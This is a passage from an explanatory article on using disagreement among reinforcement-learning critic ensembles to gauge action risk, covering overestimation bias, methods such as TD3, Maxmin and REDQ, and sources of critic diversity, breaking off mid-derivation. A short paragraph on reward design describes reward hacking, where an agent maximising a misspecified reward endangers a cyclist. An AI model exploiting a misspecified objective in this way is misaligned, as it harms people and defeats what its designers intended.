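# Q-Function Ensemble Disagreement as a Measure of Action Risk

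## Value functions, critic ensembles and three meanings of action risk

Q-function ensemble disagreement is how much several neural networks differ in their estimates of the value of the same action in the same situation. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a program that controls a robot) learns from rewards how to act. Some researchers steer the agent towards actions on which the networks disagree, because trying them yields new information, while others steer it away from those actions, because their consequences are poorly known. The second approach treats disagreement as a measure of risk, but "risk" has at least three meanings in this literature, and disagreement is directly relevant to only one of them.

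### States, rewards and Q-values

A car approaches a junction where a parked van hides the road on the left. The *state* is the information available to the car's controller at one moment: its speed, the distance to the junction and the vehicles in view. An *action* is what the controller can do next, which here is either to cross at once or to wait one time step until the view is clear. Each action brings a *reward*, a number the designer fixes in advance. In this example, the reward is −1 for each step of waiting, +20 for clearing the junction and −100 for a collision. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

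The agent tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the interaction never ends. It is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

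The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action in a given state and then following a policy:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

If γ is 0.9 in the driving example and hidden traffic hits 2% of the cars that cross blind, crossing at once has a Q-value of 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 17.6. Waiting has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 if crossing with a clear view always succeeds. A policy that takes the action with the higher Q-value crosses blind and crashes in about one of every fifty crossings.

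An agent does not know the 2% in advance and has to learn Q-values from experience. Nearly all methods do this with the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. A *critic*, the neural network that estimates Q-values, therefore learns towards the *target*

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. Say the critic now puts waiting at 12, and puts crossing from the next state at 18. The target for waiting is −1 + 0.9 × 18 = 15.2, and an update that closes a tenth of the gap moves the estimate from 12 to 12.32. If the episode ends with the action, the target is the reward alone.

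The target contains one of the critic's own estimates, so an error in that estimate carries over into the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the estimate for the next state is 5 points too high, the target for the present one is 4.5 points too high. To make training more stable, most implementations compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the critic, called the *target network*. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimate, which biases the target upward because the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that is too high.

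Agents usually store their experience in a *replay buffer*, a collection of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), and train on random batches from it. This lets them reuse each record and avoids batches of near-identical consecutive moments. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. If the dataset comes from cautious drivers, it may hold no record of a car accelerating past the van. The critic still outputs a value for that action, and the agent cannot correct it by trying the action during training.

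When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, the agent cannot compare every option. *Actor-critic* methods add a second network, the actor, which outputs an action directly. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate, while the critic learns from targets computed with the actor's actions. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, still train their actors this way, with a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random. This pushes the actor towards high estimates whether or not they are correct, which is one reason to want a second estimate to compare them with.

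### Five critics, three actions

A critic ensemble supplies several opinions. It consists of N critics that estimate the same Q-values and differ in, for instance, their random starting weights. For one state and one action they give N numbers, Q₁ to Q_N, which researchers summarise in five main ways:

- the mean, Q̄ = (1/N) Σ Qᵢ
- the spread, σ = √[(1/N) Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)²], which is the standard deviation
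- the minimum, the lowest of the N estimates
- the lower confidence bound, Q̄ − λσ, where λ sets the degree of caution
- the coefficient of variation, σ / Q̄

Suppose five critics score three actions at the junction. Action A is to slow down behind the van. Action B is to swing around it over a gravel verge that hardly appears in the training data. Action C is to pull out in front of a clearly visible lorry, something the car did many times in simulation.

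| Action | Five estimates | Mean | Spread | Minimum | Lower bound (λ = 1) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 | 10 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 9.86 | 0.014 |
| B | 15, 6, 12, 3, 14 | 10 | 4.7 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| C | −8, −8.1, −7.9, −8.1, −7.9 | −8 | 0.09 | −8.1 | −8.09 | −0.011 |

A and B have the same mean, but their lower confidence bounds differ by 4.5 points at λ = 1 and by 9.1 at λ = 2. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks candidate actions partly by this bound, so that an action with a high estimate that the critics disagree on does not win merely because the agent considered many candidates. The minimum is a cruder measure because it depends on a single critic, and adding a sixth critic can lower it but never raise it.

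The scale of ensemble spread depends on the task, which is the reason *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, gives for normalising it. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the spread of action A from 0.14 to 1.4, enough to trigger an alarm set at 1, without any change in what the critics have learned. The coefficient of variation is unaffected by this rescaling, but it changes when a constant is added to all Q-values. A bonus that raised every Q-value by 90 would leave the spread of action B at 4.7 but cut its coefficient from 0.47 to 0.047. The coefficient also grows without bound in magnitude as the mean approaches zero, and it is negative when the mean is below zero.

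Action C matters most for safety because it is by far the worst of the three and has the smallest spread. An alarm that responds only to spread would stop the car from driving over the gravel (B), which is uncertain, but let it pull out in front of the lorry (C), which is known to be bad. The mean, the minimum and the lower confidence bound all rank C last because its estimates are low, and its spread contributes almost nothing to that ranking.

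### Three things called risk

Authors in this field disagree about what "risk" means. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, a study of automated driving, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used it to mean the randomness of an action's outcome. *SENTINEL* (2021) also included "epistemic risk", which comes from not knowing the environment, and combined both in one measure. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) likewise penalised an action if either kind of uncertainty was high. A combined penalty may be a sensible way to choose cautious actions, but a high score does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. The word has a third meaning in ordinary speech, where a risky action is one that may well hurt somebody.

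*Unfamiliarity*, or epistemic uncertainty, means that the agent has little data about an action in a state. More data would reduce it. Hoel and colleagues gave the example of a controller that has trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver.

*Variable outcomes*, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. The same study's example is a hidden junction. The agent could learn from a million crossings how often a car comes out from behind the van, but it still couldn't predict whether one will come this time.

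*Expected harm* is the probability of damage multiplied by its severity. It can be high even when the agent has plenty of data and the outcome is certain, as with the lorry.

The three meanings of action risk overlap in practice. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguished harm that an agent can avoid once it has learned the environment, such as hitting an obstacle that never moves, from harm that remains possible even with full knowledge because the action itself can backfire.

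Spread is meant to measure unfamiliarity. Critics have to fit much the same targets where data are plentiful, so their estimates converge. Where data are scarce, little constrains the networks, and differences in their starting weights or training batches show up in their outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern.

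Randomness in outcomes, by contrast, mostly doesn't show up in the disagreement between critics, because each Q-value is already an average over possible outcomes. Suppose two networks each predict two equally likely returns for an action instead of one average. In the first case, both predict 2 and 18. In the second, one predicts 2 and 2, and the other predicts 18 and 18. The variance of the four numbers is 64 in both cases, but it comes entirely from random outcomes in the first and entirely from disagreement between the networks in the second. Ordinary critics would output only the averages, which are 10 and 10 in the first case (a standard deviation of 0) and 2 and 18 in the second (a standard deviation of 8).

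Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this separation exact. Their networks estimated quantiles of the return, the values below which given fractions of returns fall. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance between networks at each quantile, averaged over quantiles, and aleatoric uncertainty as the variance across quantiles after averaging over networks. The two add up to the total variance. Clements and colleagues estimated both with only two networks. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same split but computes it with an explicit ensemble.

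Clements and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal past a cliff. Each step subtracted 1 point and reaching the goal added 10. On the ledge, wind blew the agent off with a probability of 5%, and a fall restarted the environment. The ledge route had an expected return of 4.8, and the safe route had a certain return of 4. An agent that ignored variance kept taking the ledge and falling, and more data would not have changed this because the ledge has the higher expected return. The ledge would be risky even if the networks' value estimates for it were the same. Agents that subtracted a multiple of the aleatoric uncertainty learned the safe route. One of them used the variance within a single network, which mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and it took longer to find the safe route and fell more often before finding it.

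Ordinary ensembles separate the two uncertainties less cleanly. Their spread is meant to measure unfamiliarity, but it also reflects some of the randomness in returns. Critics trained on finite samples of noisy returns learn somewhat different averages, and the differences grow with the noise. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treated the spread of standard Q-networks as a mixture of both uncertainties, and suggested that this partly explains why agents that used it to guide exploration performed very poorly at test time.

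Harm affects these numbers only through the reward. A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, so a collision lowers it only as far as the designer's penalty allows. At the junction, a penalty of 100 made crossing blind worth 17.6, against 17 for waiting. A penalty of 200 lowers the value of crossing to 15.6, and the same policy waits, although the traffic, the data and the 2% chance of a collision are unchanged. In the cliff experiment a fall carried no penalty of its own, which is why the ledge could have the higher value. Murphy calls the general problem reward hacking. A designer can leave out a constraint, and an agent that maximises the stated reward then does something nobody wanted. If the driving reward penalises collisions with cars but not with cyclists, five well-trained critics will all assign nearly the same high value to an action that endangers a cyclist.

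### Familiar or unfamiliar, safe or dangerous

An action can be unfamiliar, dangerous, both or neither. The table shows how an ideal spread signal would behave in each case. An ideal signal tracks lack of data perfectly and responds to nothing else.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Slowing down behind the van. Spread is low and no alarm sounds, which is the right result. | Pulling out in front of the lorry. Spread is low and no alarm sounds. Only a low mean can rule the action out, and only if the reward penalises the harm. |
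| **Unfamiliar** | Driving over a verge that happens to be firm. Spread is high and the alarm sounds. The agent does lack data, but caution costs time and prevents no harm. | Driving over a verge that hides a ditch. Spread is high and the alarm sounds before any damage. |

So even a perfect signal matches danger in only two of the four cells. An alarm for unfamiliarity catches most accidents if most of them happen in conditions missing from the training data, but few if most happen in ordinary traffic. The agent cannot tell the firm verge from the one with the ditch until it has data on them, so an alarm that protects it at the ditch also produces false alarms on the firm verge.

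Real ensembles also fall short of the ideal. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted ten networks to a curve with data in separate clusters, and the spread collapsed in the gaps between clusters, where the networks had no data. This was a toy regression and not a driving task, but it shows that low spread does not prove that an input resembles the training data. *UNIQ*, by contrast, calls ensemble variance a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions unseen during training. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, had already noted that no theory guarantees meaningful uncertainty from a finite ensemble on extreme inputs.

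Wang and colleagues observe that uncertainty can also persist for actions that are well represented in the dataset, because a neural network only approximates the values it learns. They therefore measure familiarity with a separate model rather than with the critics. This model is fitted to the actions in the dataset and estimates how common each candidate action is in the current state. They use its score alongside the lower confidence bound.

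## Overestimated values and the number of critics

Several well-known methods train more than one critic to correct overestimated values, not to identify risky actions. A single critic tends to overestimate the value of whichever actions the agent picks, and additional critics can offset this error. These methods determine the number of critics and each critic's training target, so they also affect what disagreement among the critics can indicate.

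### How unbiased noise inflates a target

Suppose the car at the junction can choose among ten steering angles, each with a true value of 0. Its critic's estimates are all slightly wrong, too high as often as too low. The Q-learning target uses the highest of the ten estimates, which is nearly always above 0.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect. They assumed that the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the target is then too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.74 for ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9. The average error is largest when the actions are equally good. If one action is so much better than the rest that its estimate is always the highest, the maximum is that action's own estimate, which is right on average.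 Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, than in games with only a few good moves.

Because each target contains another estimate (*bootstrapping*), these errors build up from state to state. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions with fresh errors between −1 and 1. Taking the maximum adds 0.82 on average before discounting. If the estimates for the next state are already too high by b, the target for the present state is too high by γ(b + 0.82). With repeated updates, b settles at 0.82γ/(1 − γ), which is 7.4 for γ = 0.9 and 81 for γ = 0.99, even though no single random error is larger than 1.

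Thrun and Schwartz saw similar growth with a simulated robot that had five actions and received +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision. Learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above, even with the method that worked best on the task. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more, although the highest possible reward was 1.

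Overestimation does harm mainly when it differs between actions, because the agent only compares actions with each other. An action that leads to a state with many poorly known options is overestimated more than one that leads to a state with a single familiar option.

### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010 in *Double Q-learning*, separates the choice of the best action from the estimate of its value. The agent keeps two sets of estimates. To update the first, it finds the action a* with the highest Q₁ in the next state, but puts the other estimate of that action into the target:

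y₁ = r + γQ₂(s′, a*)

*Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) explains that the agent randomly picks which of the two to update at each step and swaps their roles accordingly. If the errors of Q₁ and Q₂ are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate an action that Q₁ overestimates by chance than any other action. The bias then disappears in the example with ten equal actions.

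When the actions' true values differ, the method tends to underestimate the maximum. Suppose the best action is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and noise leads Q₁ to pick the wrong one 10% of the time. Q₂'s estimate of the chosen action's value is correct on average, so it averages 0.9, but the true maximum is 1.

Underestimation can also harm learning, as *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) showed in a small test. Going right from the starting state ended the episode with a reward of 0. Going left led to a second state with eight actions, each with a random reward centred on μ. When μ was −0.1, going right was better, and Double Q-learning learned this fastest. When μ was +0.1, going left was better, and ordinary Q-learning learned fastest because overestimation drew it towards the noisy state, while Double Q-learning settled on an inferior policy. An agent that underestimates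 an action's value may never try it often enough to correct its estimate.

Independence is hard to achieve with neural networks. Double DQN (2016) adapted Double Q-learning to deep Q-networks and avoided training a second critic by using the target network for one of the two estimates. But the target network is an older copy of the critic, so the two share most of their errors. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still called overestimation pervasive in many reinforcement-learning algorithms, and studied design choices for a deep version of Double Q-learning, such as the network architecture and how the agent samples training batches.

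### The minimum of two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, under some basic assumptions, actor-critic methods also overestimate values. This was less obvious because these methods do not compute a maximum over all actions. However, the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, so it favours actions that the critic overestimates, much as a maximum would. They also tested DDPG, an earlier method with one critic, on two simulated walking tasks, and the average estimate over 10,000 states rose clearly above the returns that the policy obtained.

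Double DQN's shortcut barely helped here because the actor changes slowly, which left the current and target critics too similar. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated, because each one's estimates entered the other's targets and both learned from the same replay buffer. In some states, the second critic's estimate was even higher than the first's, which was already too high.

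Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two estimates in the target, in a method they called TD3:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Both critics train towards the same target, which uses the lower of two value estimates. Smoothing the target slightly over similar actions makes it less noisy. The actor trains against Q₁ alone and updates less often than the critics. Taking the minimum can push values too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation. An actor avoids undervalued actions, so their low values seldom enter later targets, but it favours overvalued actions and so spreads their errors.

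With two critics, the minimum equals a lower confidence bound. The mean Q̄ lies halfway between the estimates and the spread σ is half their difference, so the minimum is Q̄ − σ, the bound with λ = 1. If the critics estimate 12 and 8, the mean is 10, the spread is 2 and the target uses 8. Fujimoto and colleagues noted a related benefit. The expected minimum falls as the estimates become noisier, so the agent learns to prefer states with low-variance value estimates. They described the resulting policy updates as "safer", but they measured returns in simulated locomotion, not how often anything went wrong.

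### Averaging, and the minimum of N

Averaging corrects overestimation less strongly. Averaged-DQN (2017) computes the target from the mean of several recent versions of one network, and a related method averages separate networks. The mean is less noisy than a single estimate, so its maximum is less inflated, but Lan and colleagues noted that no finite average fully removes the overestimation. For ten equally good actions and errors between −1 and 1, averaging ten independent critics cuts the bias from 0.82 to about 0.28. Averaging recent versions of one network would reduce it less, because they share many errors.

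Lan and colleagues' own method, Maxmin Q-learning, can push the bias all the way through zero. It has N critics and takes the lowest estimate for each action, then the highest of these minimums over the actions. The target is

y = r + γ max over a′ of [min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

At each step, the agent usually picks one critic at random and updates it on its own random batch, which keeps the critics' errors nearly independent. Taking the maximum over actions raises the target, while taking the minimum over critics lowers it.

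The balance between the two has an exact formula in the simple case where A actions each have a true value of 0 and N critics have independent errors, uniform between −1 and 1. The lowest estimate for an action exceeds x only if all N estimates do, which has probability yᴺ, where y = (1 − x)/2, so it is at most x with probability 1 − yᴺ. The highest of the A minimums is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability (1 − yᴺ)ᴬ.

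For a quantity between −1 and 1, the expected value is 1 minus the integral of this probability over x from −1 to 1. Changing the variable from x to y doubles the integral, because x covers a range of length 2 while y covers a range of length 1:

bias = 1 − 2·I(A), where I(A) = ∫₀¹ (1 − yᴺ)ᴬ dy

Integration by parts gives I(A) = AN·[I(A − 1) − I(A)], which rearranges to I(A) = I(A − 1) · A/(A + 1/N). Since I(0) = 1, repeating this step A times gives

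bias = 1 − 2 · ∏ k/(k + 1/N), with k running from 1 to A

Lan and colleagues proved the same result using the beta function. Multiplying by γ and by the size of the largest error gives the bias in the target. For N = 1, the product is 1/(A + 1), and the formula reduces to the one from 1993.

| Critics (N) | Bias with 2 actions | Bias with 10 actions | Bias with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
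| 2 | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.29 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

Four critics cancel the bias almost exactly when there are ten actions, but they underestimate by 0.42 with two actions and overestimate by 0.43 with a hundred. No single number of critics is therefore right for every task, or even for every state of a task if the number of sensible actions varies between states.

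More critics also make the minimum less variable. In the worked example, its variance falls from 0.33 with one critic to 0.11 with four and 0.03 with ten. But this comparison assumes that every critic's errors are the same size. If a fixed amount of data is split among the critics, each becomes less accurate. Lan and colleagues calculated that in this case, with eight or more critics but not with fewer, the minimum varies less than the estimate of a single critic trained on all the data.

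Maxmin performed better than the other methods when rewards were noisy in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. On seven small games it matched or beat the alternatives. In two of those games, using more Q-functions (a larger N) slowed early learning but led to better final scores.

### REDQ: separating the bias from the noise

In Maxmin, the number of critics, N, controls both the bias and the variance, so adding critics to get steadier estimates also makes the estimates lower. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) separates the two effects. Its method, REDQ, trains N = 10 critics but takes the minimum over only M = 2 of them, chosen at random for every update. REDQ builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which takes the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, and adds a bonus for keeping the actor's choices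 random.

1. The agent creates an actor, ten critics with different random weights, a target copy of each critic and an empty replay buffer. It fills the buffer with 5,000 random steps before training begins.
2. It takes one action and stores the state, action, reward and next state.
3. It draws a batch of 256 records from the buffer and picks two of the ten critics at random.
4. For each record it samples an action a′ from the current policy in the next state, and computes y = r + γ[min(Qᵢ(s′, a′), Qⱼ(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]. Here i and j are the two chosen critics, in their target copies, and the last term is SAC's bonus for randomness, with weight α.
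5. All ten critics take a step towards this same y, and each target copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its critic.
6. The agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has made 20 updates, then adjusts the actor once to raise the mean of all ten critics plus the bonus. It then returns to step 2.

Making twenty updates per interaction lets the agent learn more from each piece of experience, which matters for a real robot that can only collect data slowly. But errors can also feed back into the targets twenty times before any new data arrives.

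Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains the division of labour between M and N. It covers a simplified version of REDQ with a finite set of actions and a table of values instead of neural networks. It assumes that, for a given state, the critics' errors average zero and are independent, and that every critic's error for a given action follows the same distribution. Under these assumptions:

- the expected bias after an update depends on M and not on N
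- with M = 1, the bias is zero or positive
- raising M never raises the bias
- if the errors have an upper limit, a large enough M makes the bias negative

The first result holds because any two critics are statistically interchangeable with any other two, so the expected target is the same whether the agent draws its pair from a pool of two or of ten. The actor learns from the mean of all the critics, and a larger pool does reduce the variance of that mean. In the worked example with ten actions, REDQ's expected bias is 0.46 for every N, while Maxmin's falls from 0.46 with two critics to −0.50 with ten.

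The theorem applies to a single update that starts from unbiased, independent errors. The errors of real critics meet neither condition soon after training begins, because the critics all learn from the same data and towards the same target. The theorem can still be useful for predicting the direction of change, but the actual level of bias has to be measured.

### What the measurements on Ant showed

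Chen and colleagues measured bias by running episodes with the current policy. For each state and action, they took the critics' mean estimate, subtracted the discounted return that followed, and divided the difference by the average size of the returns. They reported the mean and standard deviation of these errors. The standard deviation describes how much the bias varies across states and actions, so it is different from the spread, which is how much the critics differ on a single state and action.

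On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, REDQ kept a small and nearly constant underestimate for most of training. SAC with 20 updates per interaction had an average bias that fluctuated, and its errors varied widely between situations. An ensemble that used the mean of ten critics in the target fell between the two. Its average bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but its errors were less uniform and it learned more slowly. This fits the argument that a uniform bias leaves the ranking of actions intact.

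The measured underestimate has the opposite sign to the 0.46 in the worked example. This is probably because an actor choosing among continuous actions does not find the exact maximum, so maximization raises the estimate less than the formula assumes, while taking the minimum over the critics still lowers it.

Chen and colleagues then varied N and M separately on Ant, testing ensembles of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 critics. Larger ensembles generally had a steadier average bias, more even errors and better performance, and five critics already helped a great deal. Raising M lowered the average bias, as the theorem predicts. M = 2 worked best overall, and when M was too large, the underestimates made learning difficult. Maxmin, which takes the minimum over the whole ensemble, became unstable with more than three critics because negative bias built up quickly. Its earlier success in small games with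 a handful of actions did not carry over to robots with many continuous joints.

"Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning: Learning Fast Without a Model" compares REDQ's scores with those of SAC and MBPO, a method that learns a model of the environment and trains partly on experience generated by that model. Higher scores are better, and all four tasks involve making a simulated robot walk or hop.

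| Task and number of interactions | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

REDQ did better than MBPO on three of the four tasks and worse on Ant. To reach a score of 5,000 on Ant, REDQ needed 153,000 interactions and SAC needed 771,000. SAC made only one update per interaction in these runs, so the table alone does not show what the ensemble contributed. In separate runs with 20 updates per interaction, SAC performed poorly on Ant and Humanoid, so extra updates without the larger ensemble were not enough.

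### Cheaper and more adjustable corrections

Training ten critics takes a lot of computation. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DroQ, which instead uses two critics with dropout and layer normalisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, and layer normalisation rescales the signals inside it. DroQ nearly matched REDQ's scores and its control of bias on the same four tasks. One cycle of interaction and training on Ant took 954 milliseconds with DroQ and 2,336 with REDQ.

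DroQ shows that regularisation, which uses techniques such as dropout and layer normalisation to restrain what a network learns, can replace most of a large ensemble. DroQ still uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, so it does not show that regularised critics can do without this minimum. Hiraoka and colleagues also tested a single dropout critic with no minimum, which had a larger bias on all four tasks and, on three of them, learned later. That version also lacked layer normalisation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the minimum.

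In *Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles* (AQE), Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) adjusted the correction more finely by averaging the K lowest of N estimates. For action B at the junction, with estimates of 15, 6, 12, 3 and 14, the minimum is 3 and the mean is 10, while K = 3 gives 7. Lowering K or raising N makes the target more pessimistic. They used ten networks with two outputs each and found that the best K differed between tasks. They kept 10 of the 20 estimates for Hopper, 16 for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and all 20 for HalfCheetah, which made its target the ordinary mean, with no added pessimism.

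With these settings, AQE's late-stage scores on five tasks were on average 22% higher than REDQ's and 26% higher than SAC's. With K fixed at 16 for every task, these leads fell to 11% and 16%, and REDQ scored highest on Hopper. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing K separately for each task.

The right amount of correction can also change during training. In the worked example, doubling every error doubles the bias without changing its sign. Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, considered critics whose errors differ in size, as happens when some have been updated more recently than others. In one of their calculations, a minimum over fewer than four critics was sure to overestimate and a minimum over more than nine was sure to underestimate. Both limits changed with the size of the errors.

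Their method, AdaEQ, therefore adjusts M during training. The agent runs a test episode, compares its estimates with the actual returns, and uses a larger subset if the estimates are too high and a smaller one if they are too low. On simulated robots, AdaEQ kept the bias nearer zero and earned higher returns than REDQ and Averaged-DQN. This feedback requires test episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but may be costly or dangerous elsewhere.

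### Why removing the bias does not calibrate the spread

A warning signal is calibrated if its size matches the actual errors, so that a spread of 2 goes with errors of about 2. These corrections adjust the level of the estimates, which the spread does not depend on, and none of them is designed to calibrate the spread. Suppose five critics estimate an action's value at 15, 15.1, 14.9, 15 and 15, and its true value is 10. Subtracting 5 from each estimate removes the bias entirely but leaves the spread at 0.06, which is far too small for the average estimate's error of 5 before the correction and too large for its error of 0 afterwards.

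The corrections also work best when the critics' errors are independent, and the spread depends on the same condition to reveal those errors. In the example with ten equal actions, suppose that all ten critics make the same mistake about each action. The minimum over the critics then equals each critic's estimate, so the bias stays at 0.82 and the spread is zero. Real ensembles lie between this case and full independence. Training every critic towards the same target, as TD3 and REDQ do, tends to give them shared errors.

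Measurements of bias cannot settle the matter either, because they cover only actions that the policy takes. Chen and colleagues compared estimates with returns from the policy's own trajectories, and AdaEQ gets its feedback the same way. An ensemble can have almost no bias on ten thousand familiar manoeuvres and still overrate the gravel verge by 10 points while all its critics agree. The car never drives over the verge in the test episodes, so the average does not include this error.

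Designers also choose N, M and K to get high returns, and very different ensembles can produce the same returns. DroQ with two critics performed about as well as REDQ with ten, but a standard deviation computed from two numbers is a much rougher measure than one computed from ten. An engineer setting an alarm threshold would need to know how large the errors are at each level of spread, including for actions the agent has rarely tried.

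## What makes critics disagree

Critics disagree only because designers make them differ in their starting weights, training data, fixed random components or targets. Five identical networks trained on the same data towards the same targets would give identical estimates. The choice of targets also determines whether uncertainty about a later state is reflected in the spread of estimates for the action that leads there.

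### Starting weights and data masks

Critics start with different random weights, so their Q-value estimates still differ after training where data are scarce. The size of the difference depends on how the networks extrapolate, which designers do not control directly.

The *bootstrap*, a standard method in statistics, makes estimates differ by varying the data. It draws many resamples from the original dataset, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and fits a separate estimate to each. Any one record is missing from about 37% of resamples. An estimate that depends on a single record therefore changes a lot between resamples, while one that depends on thousands changes very little.

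*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapted this idea to deep Q-networks. Its agent has one shared network that processes the screen image and ten output layers, or *heads*, each with its own Q-value estimates. For every episode, the agent draws a mask of ten flags, one per head, each equal to 1 with probability p, and stores it with the data. A head trains only on episodes for which its flag is 1. With p = 0.5, a manoeuvre that occurred in one episode is in the training data of about five heads, while for one that occurred in a hundred episodes, every head trains on about fifty of them. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and follows it to the end, so it tries the actions that head rates highly.

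The masks made little difference to the agent's Atari scores, whatever the value of p, so Osband and colleagues set p = 1 to save computation, and every head trained on all the data. They compared only game scores and did not measure the spread between heads. With p = 1, the remaining differences came from the starting weights, and possibly from the targets. Each head learns from its own target network, so a small initial difference can grow as the heads fit different targets. Osband and colleagues warned that random starting weights would not maintain enough diversity in every setting.

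Resampling cannot create disagreement about something that never varies in the data. If every recorded reward is zero, every resample contains only zero rewards, and all ten heads may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited.

### Fixed random priors

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a random network to each critic and never training it:

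Q_k = f_k + βp_k

Here f_k is the trainable part of critic k, p_k is its fixed random network, called the *prior*, and β sets the prior's scale. Training adjusts f_k so that the sum fits the targets. Suppose β = 1 and slowing down behind the van is worth 10 according to the data. If two critics have prior outputs of 3 and −2 for this action, their trainable parts learn 7 and 12, and both sums are 10. On the gravel verge, the prior outputs are −4 and 5. If the trainable parts still output 7 and 12 there, the estimates are 3 and 17. Without priors, both trainable parts would have learned 10 and might both have predicted 10 on the verge.

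The method is exactly justified when the critics are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and training adds noise to the targets and a suitable penalty on the trainable weights. Each trained critic is then a random sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible given the prior beliefs and the data. The spread of many such critics is therefore the correct epistemic uncertainty, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

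Osband and colleagues tested the priors on an N × N grid where the agent drops one row per step and chooses left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that goes right every time receives the reward of 1. Every other policy earns zero or less, and an agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward. With 20 critics and grids up to N = 60, only the ensemble with priors solved the large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. A more obvious way to preserve differences is to penalise the weights for moving away from their random starting values, but this gave little or no benefit. On a harder version of balancing a pole on a cart, no method without priors earned any positive reward.

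These results show that priors keep critics disagreeing where the data contain no reward, but not that the spread is the right size. Doubling β doubles the prior's contribution at an unfamiliar action, so the designer's choice of β partly determines how much the critics disagree there.

### Carrying uncertainty back from later states

Suppose a self-driving car can stay in a lane it has driven many times, but the lane now ends at a gravel verge. The car can predict the next second, but the value of staying in the lane is uncertain because it also depends on what happens on the gravel. A measure of the risk of staying in the lane has to include that uncertainty.

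Ordinary training can lose this uncertainty. Osband and colleagues considered an estimate X, with mean μ and variance σ², that learns towards an uncertain target Y, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². If X and Y are independent, the expected squared error is

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

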